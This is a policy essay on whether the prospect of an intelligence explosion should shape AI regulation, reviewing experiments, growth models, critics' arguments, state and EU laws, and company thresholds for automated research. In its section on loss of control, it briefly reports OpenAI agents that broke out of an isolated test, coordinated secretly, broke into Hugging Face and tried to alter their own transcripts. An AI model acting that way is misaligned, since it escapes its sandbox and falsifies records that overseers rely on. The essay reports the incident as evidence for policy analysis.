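Many critics share O'Sullivan's view that superintelligence distracts from present harms (the "distraction claim"). *Big bang, low bar* quotes a well-known version from a 2023 *Nature* editorial, which urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A committee of the British House of Lords did not rule out catastrophic risks, but it also warned that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material.

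The claim could be true even if everyone is sincere, because parliaments have limited time, foundations have limited budgets, and a story about the end of humanity is more dramatic than one about a faulty benefits system. Companies might also prefer rules for future systems to penalties for the ones they already sell. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

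*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction claim into steps and questions the causes it assumes. Critics say, for example, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk, and more investment need not reduce attention to present harms. The paper more readily accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from current harms. These are reasons to look for evidence of distraction, since each step could be true in some places and false in others.

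### What alarming headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results.

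The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group read five headlines and short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

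In the June experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them. They gave both kinds of harm similar ratings for impact. This held even among people who had just read the existential headlines.

The table gives the changes that the existential headlines produced, with a dash where Hoes and Gilardi report no result.

| Rating | February | May | June |
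|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines clearly made existential harm seem more possible. In February they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, which is the opposite of what distraction would do. The other changes in ratings of immediate harm could be due to chance, after correction for the large number of hypotheses.

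The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that fits the distraction claim. After the correction, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it would be wrong to ignore it. But the June experiment did not reproduce it, even with more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one of each kind. Judging by the published figures, the June result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real.

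In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. The experiments are good evidence that reading a few frightening headlines does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They do not test the effect of years of exposure, because participants gave their ratings in the same survey in which they read the headlines.

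### Why newspapers and parliaments need separate study

Survey respondents can become more worried about every AI risk at once, but institutions have to choose which risks to spend time and money on. Suppose a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI. If it spends three on superintelligence, seven remain for hiring software, deepfakes and everything else, even if every member is now more worried about those harms than before. A regulator's staff, a foundation's grants and a newspaper's front page are limited in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that does not settle questions about agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

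News coverage is the easiest of these to study because the articles are public. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which examines the Swedish debate, cites an earlier analysis of English-language Western media in which 47% of articles centred on AI explicitly addressed risks. It also cites evidence that coverage rises sharply around AI breakthroughs and policy debates. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that news media tend to emphasise socioeconomic and environmental risks, and that coverage varies by country and, in the United States, by the outlet's politics. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analyses coverage in both richer and poorer countries, on the grounds that the media influence which issues the public thinks about.

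The emphasis on socioeconomic and environmental risks is evidence against the strongest version of the distraction claim, that superintelligence drives present harms out of the news. A weaker version could still be true, because nobody knows how much coverage those harms would have received otherwise. Coverage of present harms can also shrink as a share of AI articles while growing in number. For example, a newspaper might print 100 articles about AI one year, 60 of them about present harms, and 250 the next year, with 100 about present harms and 80 about superintelligence. The share about present harms would fall from 60% to 40%, even though the newspaper printed 40 more articles about them.

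In a December 2023 analysis, AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald examined government policies, web searches, the social-media followings of people who work on present harms, and the funding of their organisations. He found little sign that the surge of interest in existential risk that year had reduced attention to present harms. His evidence covers institutions, which the experiments leave out, but it has no control group. Interest in every aspect of AI was growing after ChatGPT's release, which could hide some distraction from present harms.

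Legislative records would allow a stricter test. Researchers could classify hearings, bills and budget lines by the harms they address, then compare the months before and after a burst of attention to superintelligence, such as the one that followed the October 2025 statement. Committees that had already set their agendas could serve as a partial comparison group. Measures that address both present harms and risks from superintelligence would be the hardest to classify. For example, whistleblowers protected by a law covering AI companies could expose a biased product or a dangerous experiment.

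## Arguments for and against building policy on the idea

A law that protects whistleblowers can pass even if legislators disagree about superintelligence. A limit on automated AI research is harder to pass that way, because its costs make little sense to anyone who dismisses the idea of an intelligence explosion. The case for building policy on that idea has four premises:

1. An intelligence explosion within a few years is not improbable.
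2. It could do grave harm and leave little time to respond once it began.
3. Something that governments could do now would reduce the harm.
4. Governments would fail to do it if they thought about AI only in other ways, for instance as a matter of jobs, fraud or competition.

Even a 10% chance of something this serious would be enough to satisfy the first premise. The fourth premise is easy to overlook, but someone who accepts the other three could still have no use for the framing if ordinary AI policy already covered everything worth doing.

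Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make the fullest recent case. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. The Greek news site Infocom reports that the company authors signed in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employers. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Ord's proof about growth in steps does not rule this out, because the definition does not require anything to become infinite.

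### Whether an explosion is likely enough to plan for

Chan and colleagues start from the size of the workforce that automation would create, and put no number on the chance of an explosion. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers.

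That calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems, which it might not. Dean Ball made a more modest forecast in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026). He expected each leading company's effective workforce to reach the hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

The next step uses the growth model, in which *a* is the value of extra research labour and *b* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research to get 1.40 for *a* and 1.01 for *b*, which makes the returns parameter *r* about 1.4. If AI did all the research, each doubling of software quality would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take 17 months, and AI would then be improving ten times as fast as today.

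Small changes in *a* greatly affect how long the speed-up takes. If *a* were 1.11 instead of 1.40, *r* would be 1.1, and the same tenfold speed-up would take about five years. For two of the three fields, the 90% intervals for *r* extend below 1. Chan and colleagues accept that growth in computing power probably inflated the estimates. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which could make them too low.

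Chan and colleagues have even less evidence about some other obstacles. Training runs can take three months or more, and nobody has direct evidence of how much that would slow the loop. Companies might avoid the delay by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, but it is unclear how much progress that would allow. They also say they lack data on which research tasks will be hard to automate. They conclude that a coherent path to an explosion exists and fits the evidence, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast.

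The strongest objections to the first premise, pressed by Thorstad and others, concern diminishing returns. Noah Smith, an economics writer who reviewed the dispute on his blog Noahpinion in November 2026, cites a counterargument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem in about three years because it could practise on problems with checkable answers. He adds that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person. That figure counts hours of thought, and the automated researcher would still have to wait a week for an experiment that needs a week on the chips.

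Rejecting the premise outright requires a lot of confidence. Someone who accepted Clark's 60% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, and gave full automation a one-in-five chance of setting off an intelligence explosion, would put the overall chance of an explosion by that route at 12%. To get down to 1%, they would have to lower the one-in-five estimate to one in 60, or to one in 30 if they also halved Clark's figure. The evidence on *r* is too poor to support either odds that long or the view that an explosion is the most likely outcome.

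### Whether harm could arrive before society adapts

Chan and colleagues describe three dangers. One is that threats would arrive sooner while defences lagged behind. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

People could also lose control of the research. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test coordinated through a makeshift message board. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. If systems behaved like this while building their successors, they could pass on faults that no person understood well enough to find.

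The third danger is that a modest lead becomes overwhelming. Courts, parliaments and rival companies can check a powerful organisation only while it cannot vastly out-think them. A country that expected its rival to gain such a lead might attack first, so the expectation could cause a conflict even if an intelligence explosion never happened.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think society would have far more time than this suggests. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. A new AI method has to become a product, people have to decide to use it, and organisations have to restructure around it. Each stage limits how fast AI can change society. Since they expect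 benefits and harms to come mainly from the use of AI, they consider the speed of laboratory progress largely irrelevant.

Their examples show why smarter software would not remove these limits. A sepsis-prediction tool sold by the health-records company Epic looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Electric motors raised productivity little for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned board games in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but this took more than 20 years because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

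Even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies must redesign their work and people must learn when to trust the systems. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) makes this point amid the industry's enthusiasm for self-improving AI. The argument is convincing for hospitals, factories and most jobs.

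The argument is weaker for the dangers that worry Chan and colleagues most. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers need not wait for the hospital to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Their case about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, which slow adoption does not determine. The attack on Hugging Face also came from unreleased models. A system that does research inside a company is already in use, even if the company never sells it.

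*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, rejects the whole approach. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement and become so capable that every argument about what it cannot do will be irrelevant. That answer only works for readers who already expect an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reply that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because many limits on AI lie outside the system and a better technical design cannot remove them. For example, even a brilliant model would have to wait for the results of a drug trial.

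The second premise therefore holds for a narrower set of harms than its defenders sometimes suggest. Cyberattacks, engineered diseases, loss of control inside a company and a sudden concentration of power could all happen too fast for society to respond in time. Mass unemployment within months of a breakthrough is much less plausible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI might surpass people in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it does so generally, which would give society more warning.

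### What slowing down would buy

Smith accepts that an intelligence explosion would matter enormously, but he doubts that policy could do much about it. He argues that if some level of capability sets off an explosion, AI will reach that level sooner or later. Halving the speed of progress would only delay the explosion, for example from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith, like Vinge, thinks no government could bring that about. He also expects research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) to fall behind as soon as progress became explosive, leaving the superintelligent system to decide its own alignment.

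The value of five extra years depends on what people would do with them. Suppose hospitals, power grids and laboratories need eight years from now to strengthen their defences. An explosion in 2032 would come about two years too early, while one in 2037 would come after they had finished. If the work needed 30 years, the delay would achieve little. For alignment, the value of the delay depends on whether methods that work on systems before the explosion would still work on the first systems able to drive one. Smith assumes they would not, and nobody has shown otherwise.

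His calculation also covers only the approach to the threshold. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways of limiting what happens after it. Governments might restrict how much capabilities could rise within a given period, require better monitoring before a company expanded its automated research, or prepare to pause particular computing jobs in a data centre. They might also require companies to run some systems on networks with no outside connection. If progress were limited to twice today's pace, a year's worth of progress at the present rate would take six months instead of five weeks, which is still fast but leaves time to deliberate.

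Such a limit would work only if other countries observed it too, so Chan and colleagues recommend building the tools to verify an agreement before anyone signs one. They also admit that governments could abuse the power. A badly designed mechanism might let an administration slow down every company except one it favours.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about that kind of power than Smith is. In their 2026 essay, they respond to Thompson, a journalist who shares their view of AI and jobs but thinks AI's unforeseen dangers justify "extraordinary" intervention. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated instead of demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders.

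Opponents of restricting access to AI compare it with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed with great effort. That effort had a chance because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, since the core techniques are well known and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. Keeping dangerous capabilities away from the public would take ever stricter controls on what people may publish and build. The United States tried similar controls on encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals. It restricted exports and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software, but later dropped most of the restrictions on the technology, which now protects online banking.

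They would rather spend the effort on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders made good use of these tools because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Governments could pay people to find flaws in the software used by schools and power grids as well as by technology companies. They could also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help against diseases made with or without AI.

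The case for resilience is strong, although Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government has done little to build it. It would require funding from legislators and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. But they object mainly to controls on what the public may use, and most of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose concern research inside companies. A government could pause an automated research project without taking any model away from customers. Better defences at a hospital would also do little against AI systems that had escaped their own company's control, or against an official who used such systems to seize power.

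It is fair to ask supporters of strong measures where they would stop. Chan and colleagues, for example, propose stricter rules for companies above some "meaningful threshold" of research ability but leave policymakers to set it.

### Whether policy needs the idea at all

Officials who see AI as a consumer product will focus mostly on the day a company releases it. Under the explosion framing, the months before release matter just as much, because the company is then using its new model to build the next one. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not cover this internal use adequately or do not specify what companies must report. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. These gaps are the best evidence for the fourth premise,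 since legislators wrote both laws with catastrophic risks in mind and still missed this case.

Smith's second argument supports the opposite conclusion. He notes that nobody calls AI's recent leap in mathematics an explosion, yet he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years at the present steady rate. If so, governments already have reason to prepare, and arguing about a sudden leap only delays that preparation. He also doubts that smooth progress in AI would bring smooth economic change. Technologies tend to reach a point where a particular industry suddenly finds them worth adopting, so steady progress could cause a series of shocks in individual industries.

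This is a good reason to prepare before experts agree about an intelligence explosion. But the speed of AI progress affects which preparations would work. An agency that takes a year to write a safety standard could keep up with a new generation of models every year. If a new generation arrived every five weeks, the standard would be about ten generations old when it took effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree on a surprising amount with people who do expect an explosion. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, they and three *AI 2027* authors list eleven points of agreement. Both sides think that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that developers should face independent audits and publish their safety measures. Both want governments to hire people who understand the technology.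 Both also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn from using it.

Narayanan and Kapoor define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. They accept that if anyone deployed it within ten years, their framework would have failed or lost its usefulness, but they think it will take much longer because building it would require slow feedback from the real world. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

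In 2025 both sides agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast that Lifland and colleagues published a year later. The policy points both sides agreed on have held up better because they do not depend on dates.

The agreement also supports both sides of the fourth premise. Audits, better-informed governments and whistleblower protection evidently don't require belief in an explosion. But the last of the eleven points is that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and that governments should look out for a secret intelligence explosion or anything remotely similar. Governments can't do that without considering the possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the event unlikely and still want someone to watch for it, so the idea can guide policy without anyone having to believe in it.

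Rejecting the idea of a singularity does not justify leaving AI unregulated. A reviewer of *AI as Normal Technology* on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, points out that the paper's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### Two other framings

In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell says both sides are asking the wrong questions when they argue about how fast AI will change the world and whether it will become a monster with plans of its own. He starts instead from Cosma Shalizi's 2010 claim that the singularity has already happened, as the Industrial Revolution. It brought unpredictable technological growth, a disorienting transformation of human life, and vast impersonal systems that nobody fully controls. Shalizi dated its end to 1918, but Farrell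 thinks it is still going on.

Markets and bureaucracies are impersonal systems that process far more information than any person could. Markets reduce it to prices, and bureaucracies sort people and cases into categories. Farrell says that large language models do something similar with written culture. That makes them a social technology, and the important questions are about how they change relations between people. In a benefits office, for example, claimants might use a chatbot to write their appeals while officials use another to summarise them. The number of appeals might triple while fewer people read any of them. The government would still have to decide who should have the final say, even if the models became faster.

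Farrell's framing also explains slow adoption better than a list of obstacles does. New technology often spreads slowly because people are fighting over who will benefit from it, and policy can affect who wins. But the framing offers little help to an official who must decide how to respond to research agents that have broken out of a test. Farrell himself says that the social sciences are not ready for the task he gives them.

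Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) criticise a neighbouring idea in *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research*. Their argument is addressed to researchers, and it identifies six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use the same word for different things and think they agree.
- A vague goal encourages bad science, because no experiment clearly counts against it.
- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical ones.
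- Goals succeed through money, fashion or luck instead of merit.
- Aiming at a "general" system puts off decisions about what it is for.
- The field excludes people and disciplines that might have chosen other goals.

They want researchers to set specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and include more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

Governments that write "AGI" into a law would fall into the first trap, since companies could dispute for years whether a system qualified. This objection applies less to Chan and colleagues' case, which depends on how much AI research machines do and how fast models improve. People can at least try to measure both. The trap about values applies more directly, because whether a society should want much faster AI progress, even if it were safe, is a political choice that measuring research speed can't settle.

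### Policies worth having either way

One response to this disagreement is to choose low-regret policies, which are worth adopting whether or not an intelligence explosion comes. According to Clark, in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND recommends a similar approach for American strategy on superintelligence, saying that the government should spend money now to keep its options open because so much about the path is unknown.

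IFP has worked out the idea in most detail, in a report that assesses the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. It finds some empirical support for the claim that companies are approaching full automation of AI research, but says that the resulting speed-up and dangers are less well understood. It then gives five criteria for policies in the near term. They should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
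- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its dangers never materialise;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

The third criterion is the test for low regret. The others cover ways a measure that passes it could still go wrong. A small licensing fee, for instance, might pass the third but fail the fifth if a few large companies gained control of the licences.

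IFP treats pacing as an if-then rule. The government and experts would first specify which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, or doing research that made further automation safer. Under this rule, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. People who expect no intelligence explosion could accept the rule more easily than a general slowdown, because they would expect no company to ever reach a threshold.

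The threshold is the weak point, because checking whether progress has reached a given speed could take longer than an intelligence explosion would allow. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up, and its own staff still disagree about the answer. Moving chips to customers might also slow progress less than it seems, since customers bring in revenue that buys more chips.

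IFP proposes 23 measures, most of which seem to meet its criteria. It wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI, at least $84 million a year. It recommends spending on defences against cyberattacks and epidemics. It also wants work to begin on verification technology, including a data centre where outsiders could check what the chips were doing, because a treaty negotiated in a hurry would have to rely on tools that already existed.

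Seven of the 23 measures aim to extend America's lead over China, for example through tighter controls on chip exports. IFP argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to deal with the risks. But if an intelligence explosion could lead a rival to strike first for fear of being left behind, widening the gap could make a strike more likely. Whether these measures are low-regret therefore depends on assumptions about China that are not part of the five criteria.

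IFP also differs from Chan and colleagues on data about automation. IFP would let companies publish it voluntarily and reserve legal duties for risk management, incident reports, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how models should behave. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making standard reports compulsory. The voluntary approach is easier to pass, but it is least effective for companies with the most to hide. Confidential reports to a government seem a reasonable compromise.

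### Five measures at three speeds

Comparing three hypothetical cases shows how much particular measures depend on the framing. In the slow case, AI improves no faster than it does today and takes decades to spread. In the fast case, it improves twice as quickly, which is roughly what METR estimates for Anthropic, and in the explosive case ten times as quickly, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. The ratings below are rough judgements and assume competent administration.

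| Measure | Slow | Fast | Explosive | Dependence on the framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Worth its cost | Worth its cost | Worth its cost, if reports arrive quickly | Low |
| Embedded auditors | Doubtful | Worth its cost | Very valuable | Moderate |
| Cyber defence | Worth its cost | Worth its cost | Worth its cost, but may not be enough | Low |
| Cap on automated research | Not worth its cost | Doubtful | Very valuable if rivals comply | High |
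| Ban on superintelligence | Hard to justify yet | Depends on how near superintelligence is | Very valuable if enforceable worldwide | Moderate |

**Incident reporting** is useful at any speed of AI progress, because one company can learn from another's accident. The framing affects details such as deadlines. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those that involve internal use. If AI were improving ten times as fast as now, those three days would bring as much progress as a month does today.

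**Embedded auditors** would work inside AI companies, much as government inspectors work at American nuclear power plants. They need access to valuable secrets, which is a drawback on top of the cost of their salaries. If progress is slow, an annual visit might do almost as well. They are still attractive because nobody knows which of the three cases is the real one, and people inside the companies are best placed to find out.

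The threat from human criminals is enough to justify spending on cyber defence. In an intelligence explosion, AI could find and repair flaws as quickly as it exploits them, but a hospital would still need someone to approve and install the repairs.

The case for a **cap on automated research** depends most heavily on the framing. Suppose a strict cap sacrifices one unit of benefit if no explosion is coming and brings a net gain of ten units if one is. The cap is then worthwhile if the chance of an explosion is above one in 11, or about 9%. If rivals ignore the cap and the gain falls to two units, the chance has to be above one in three. A cap that applied only above a threshold, as IFP's version of pacing would, sacrifices much less benefit when progress is slow, so a far smaller chance would justify it.

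The case for a **ban on superintelligence** depends less on the singularity framing than its supporters and critics often assume. Steady progress could also produce superhuman AI, as Smith expects, so anyone who thinks nobody should build it has a reason to support a ban however fast AI advances. The prospect of an intelligence explosion makes a ban more urgent, because the last safe moment to stop could pass unnoticed. But it does not make a ban easier to enforce, and if some countries ignored the ban, the least careful developer could take the lead.

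The order in which governments adopt these measures also matters. A cap with a threshold is useless until somebody can tell when a company has crossed it, and auditors would need months inside the companies to learn what normal progress looks like there. A government that doubts there will be an intelligence explosion but wants to be able to respond to one would therefore have to send in auditors well before deciding whether to impose a cap.

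## What governments and companies have done with the idea

Governments have known about the idea of an intelligence explosion for at least ten years. Their documents show when they took it up and what they did next, but not what they would have done if they had thought about AI differently. Comparing countries helps a little, as does comparing agreements that two countries made before and after one of them adopted a new vocabulary. It also helps to separate the use of a word from any duty that follows. The laws that bind AI companies hardly mention superintelligence, and the official documents of autumn 2026 that use the word most create almost no duties.

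### From the 2016 report to Bletchley

In October 2016 the US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy for the White House, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council explained Good's feedback loop and noted that people called the result an "intelligence explosion" or "singularity". It accepted what it took to be the consensus of industry experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

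The council also argued that the right policies were almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified. It said a government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund research on the more distant ones. This early version of the low-regret argument was sound if the council was right that an intelligence explosion was decades off, because then nobody needed to decide on a cap on automated research in 2016. When forecasts shorten to a few years, the right policies start to depend on whether the concerns are justified.

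The idea did have a small influence on the recommendations. The council wanted the government to monitor AI milestones in other countries. It also wanted companies to tell the government when a milestone was likely soon, though they had no duty to do so.

Seven years later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British government's AI Safety Summit. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned the problem of controlling them. It also covered bias and privacy, but did not mention a singularity or an intelligence explosion. The signatories promised to identify shared risks and develop their own policies, so no country had to pass a law.

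The steps that followed the summit had more effect than the summit itself. Britain set up a government institute to test advanced models. At a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

Companies and evaluators, not governments, devised this approach. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. Governments then endorsed the format, and California later made part of it compulsory. This sequence supports the complaint that the industry sets the terms of the debate, although a legislature may copy an industry practice because it is the only one available.

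### How self-improvement entered the law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Its preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible dangers. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out how companies can comply. Signatories must assess every model with systemic risk for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The code lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of other AI models as possible sources of loss of control.

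Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so they have to satisfy the rest of the Act by other means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company that signs the code therefore has to look for dangerous self-improvement, but it can improve its models as fast as it likes if it judges the risk acceptable by criteria it wrote itself. The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. It is unclear how far the Act covers models used only inside a company, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

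California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from unreleased models they use internally. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of those internal risks, usually every three months. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

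Neither state limits the speed of AI research or requires a company to report how much of that research is done by AI. An official in California could read a company's accurate quarterly summaries and still not know that its models were improving twice as fast as before. The duty to report on internal use is still the closest American law has come to what people who fear an intelligence explosion want, and legislators wrote it in terms of catastrophic risk and control.

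Federal measures have been less durable. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the training of very large models to the government, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI also highlighted AI that develops better AI. The October 2024 memorandum asked the government's testing institute to check whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models, and companies took part voluntarily.

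Trump's orders began from a different concern. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which he signed on 2 June, credits American leadership in AI to talent and a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. According to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), the order mainly instructs agencies to strengthen their AI-enabled cyber defences and work with industry on secure deployment. The government could order these measures without taking a position on an intelligence explosion.

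### Company thresholds for automated research

AI companies have written about the feedback loop much more openly than legislators have. Transformer quotes OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, which described a model that improves itself and can then make more improvements. OpenAI warned that such a burst of progress "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had thresholds for this risk.

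| Company and version | Threshold | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
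| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at a similar cost | Still stronger security |

OpenAI's critical threshold is a fivefold speed-up, so a company whose progress had doubled would still be well below it. Google DeepMind's version uses the word "substantially", which leaves the company to decide what counts. All of these rules are promises that companies set for themselves and can change, although European and Californian law now require large developers to publish a framework of some kind and follow it.

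Anthropic's threshold became the most important of them in early November 2026, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its S-1, the registration document that US law requires for such a sale, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the definition in the policy that took effect in July. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

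Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. She bases this on her reading of the policy and on the assessment, which put the speed-up at about 1.9 times. Whether Anthropic has "already" crossed the threshold or will do so "imminently" may depend on the baseline. METR compared progress since October 2025 with the average rate over an earlier period, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on average but 12 during their best sustained stretch, a present rate of 19 is 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the best. Anthropic decides which comparison to use.

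Crossing the threshold does not necessarily stop development. In 2025, Anthropic's policy tied a similar threshold to much stricter security against theft of its models. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and, as TIME reported, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company that reaches the threshold because it is racing is therefore least likely to stop when the race is close.

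So far, the visible consequence has been disclosure. In 2016 the council asked companies to tell the government about approaching milestones, and ten years later Anthropic disclosed one in its S-1 because it was selling shares. Investors can sue a company over material misstatements in an S-1, so Anthropic has a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a blog post.

### How Washington renamed artificial intelligence

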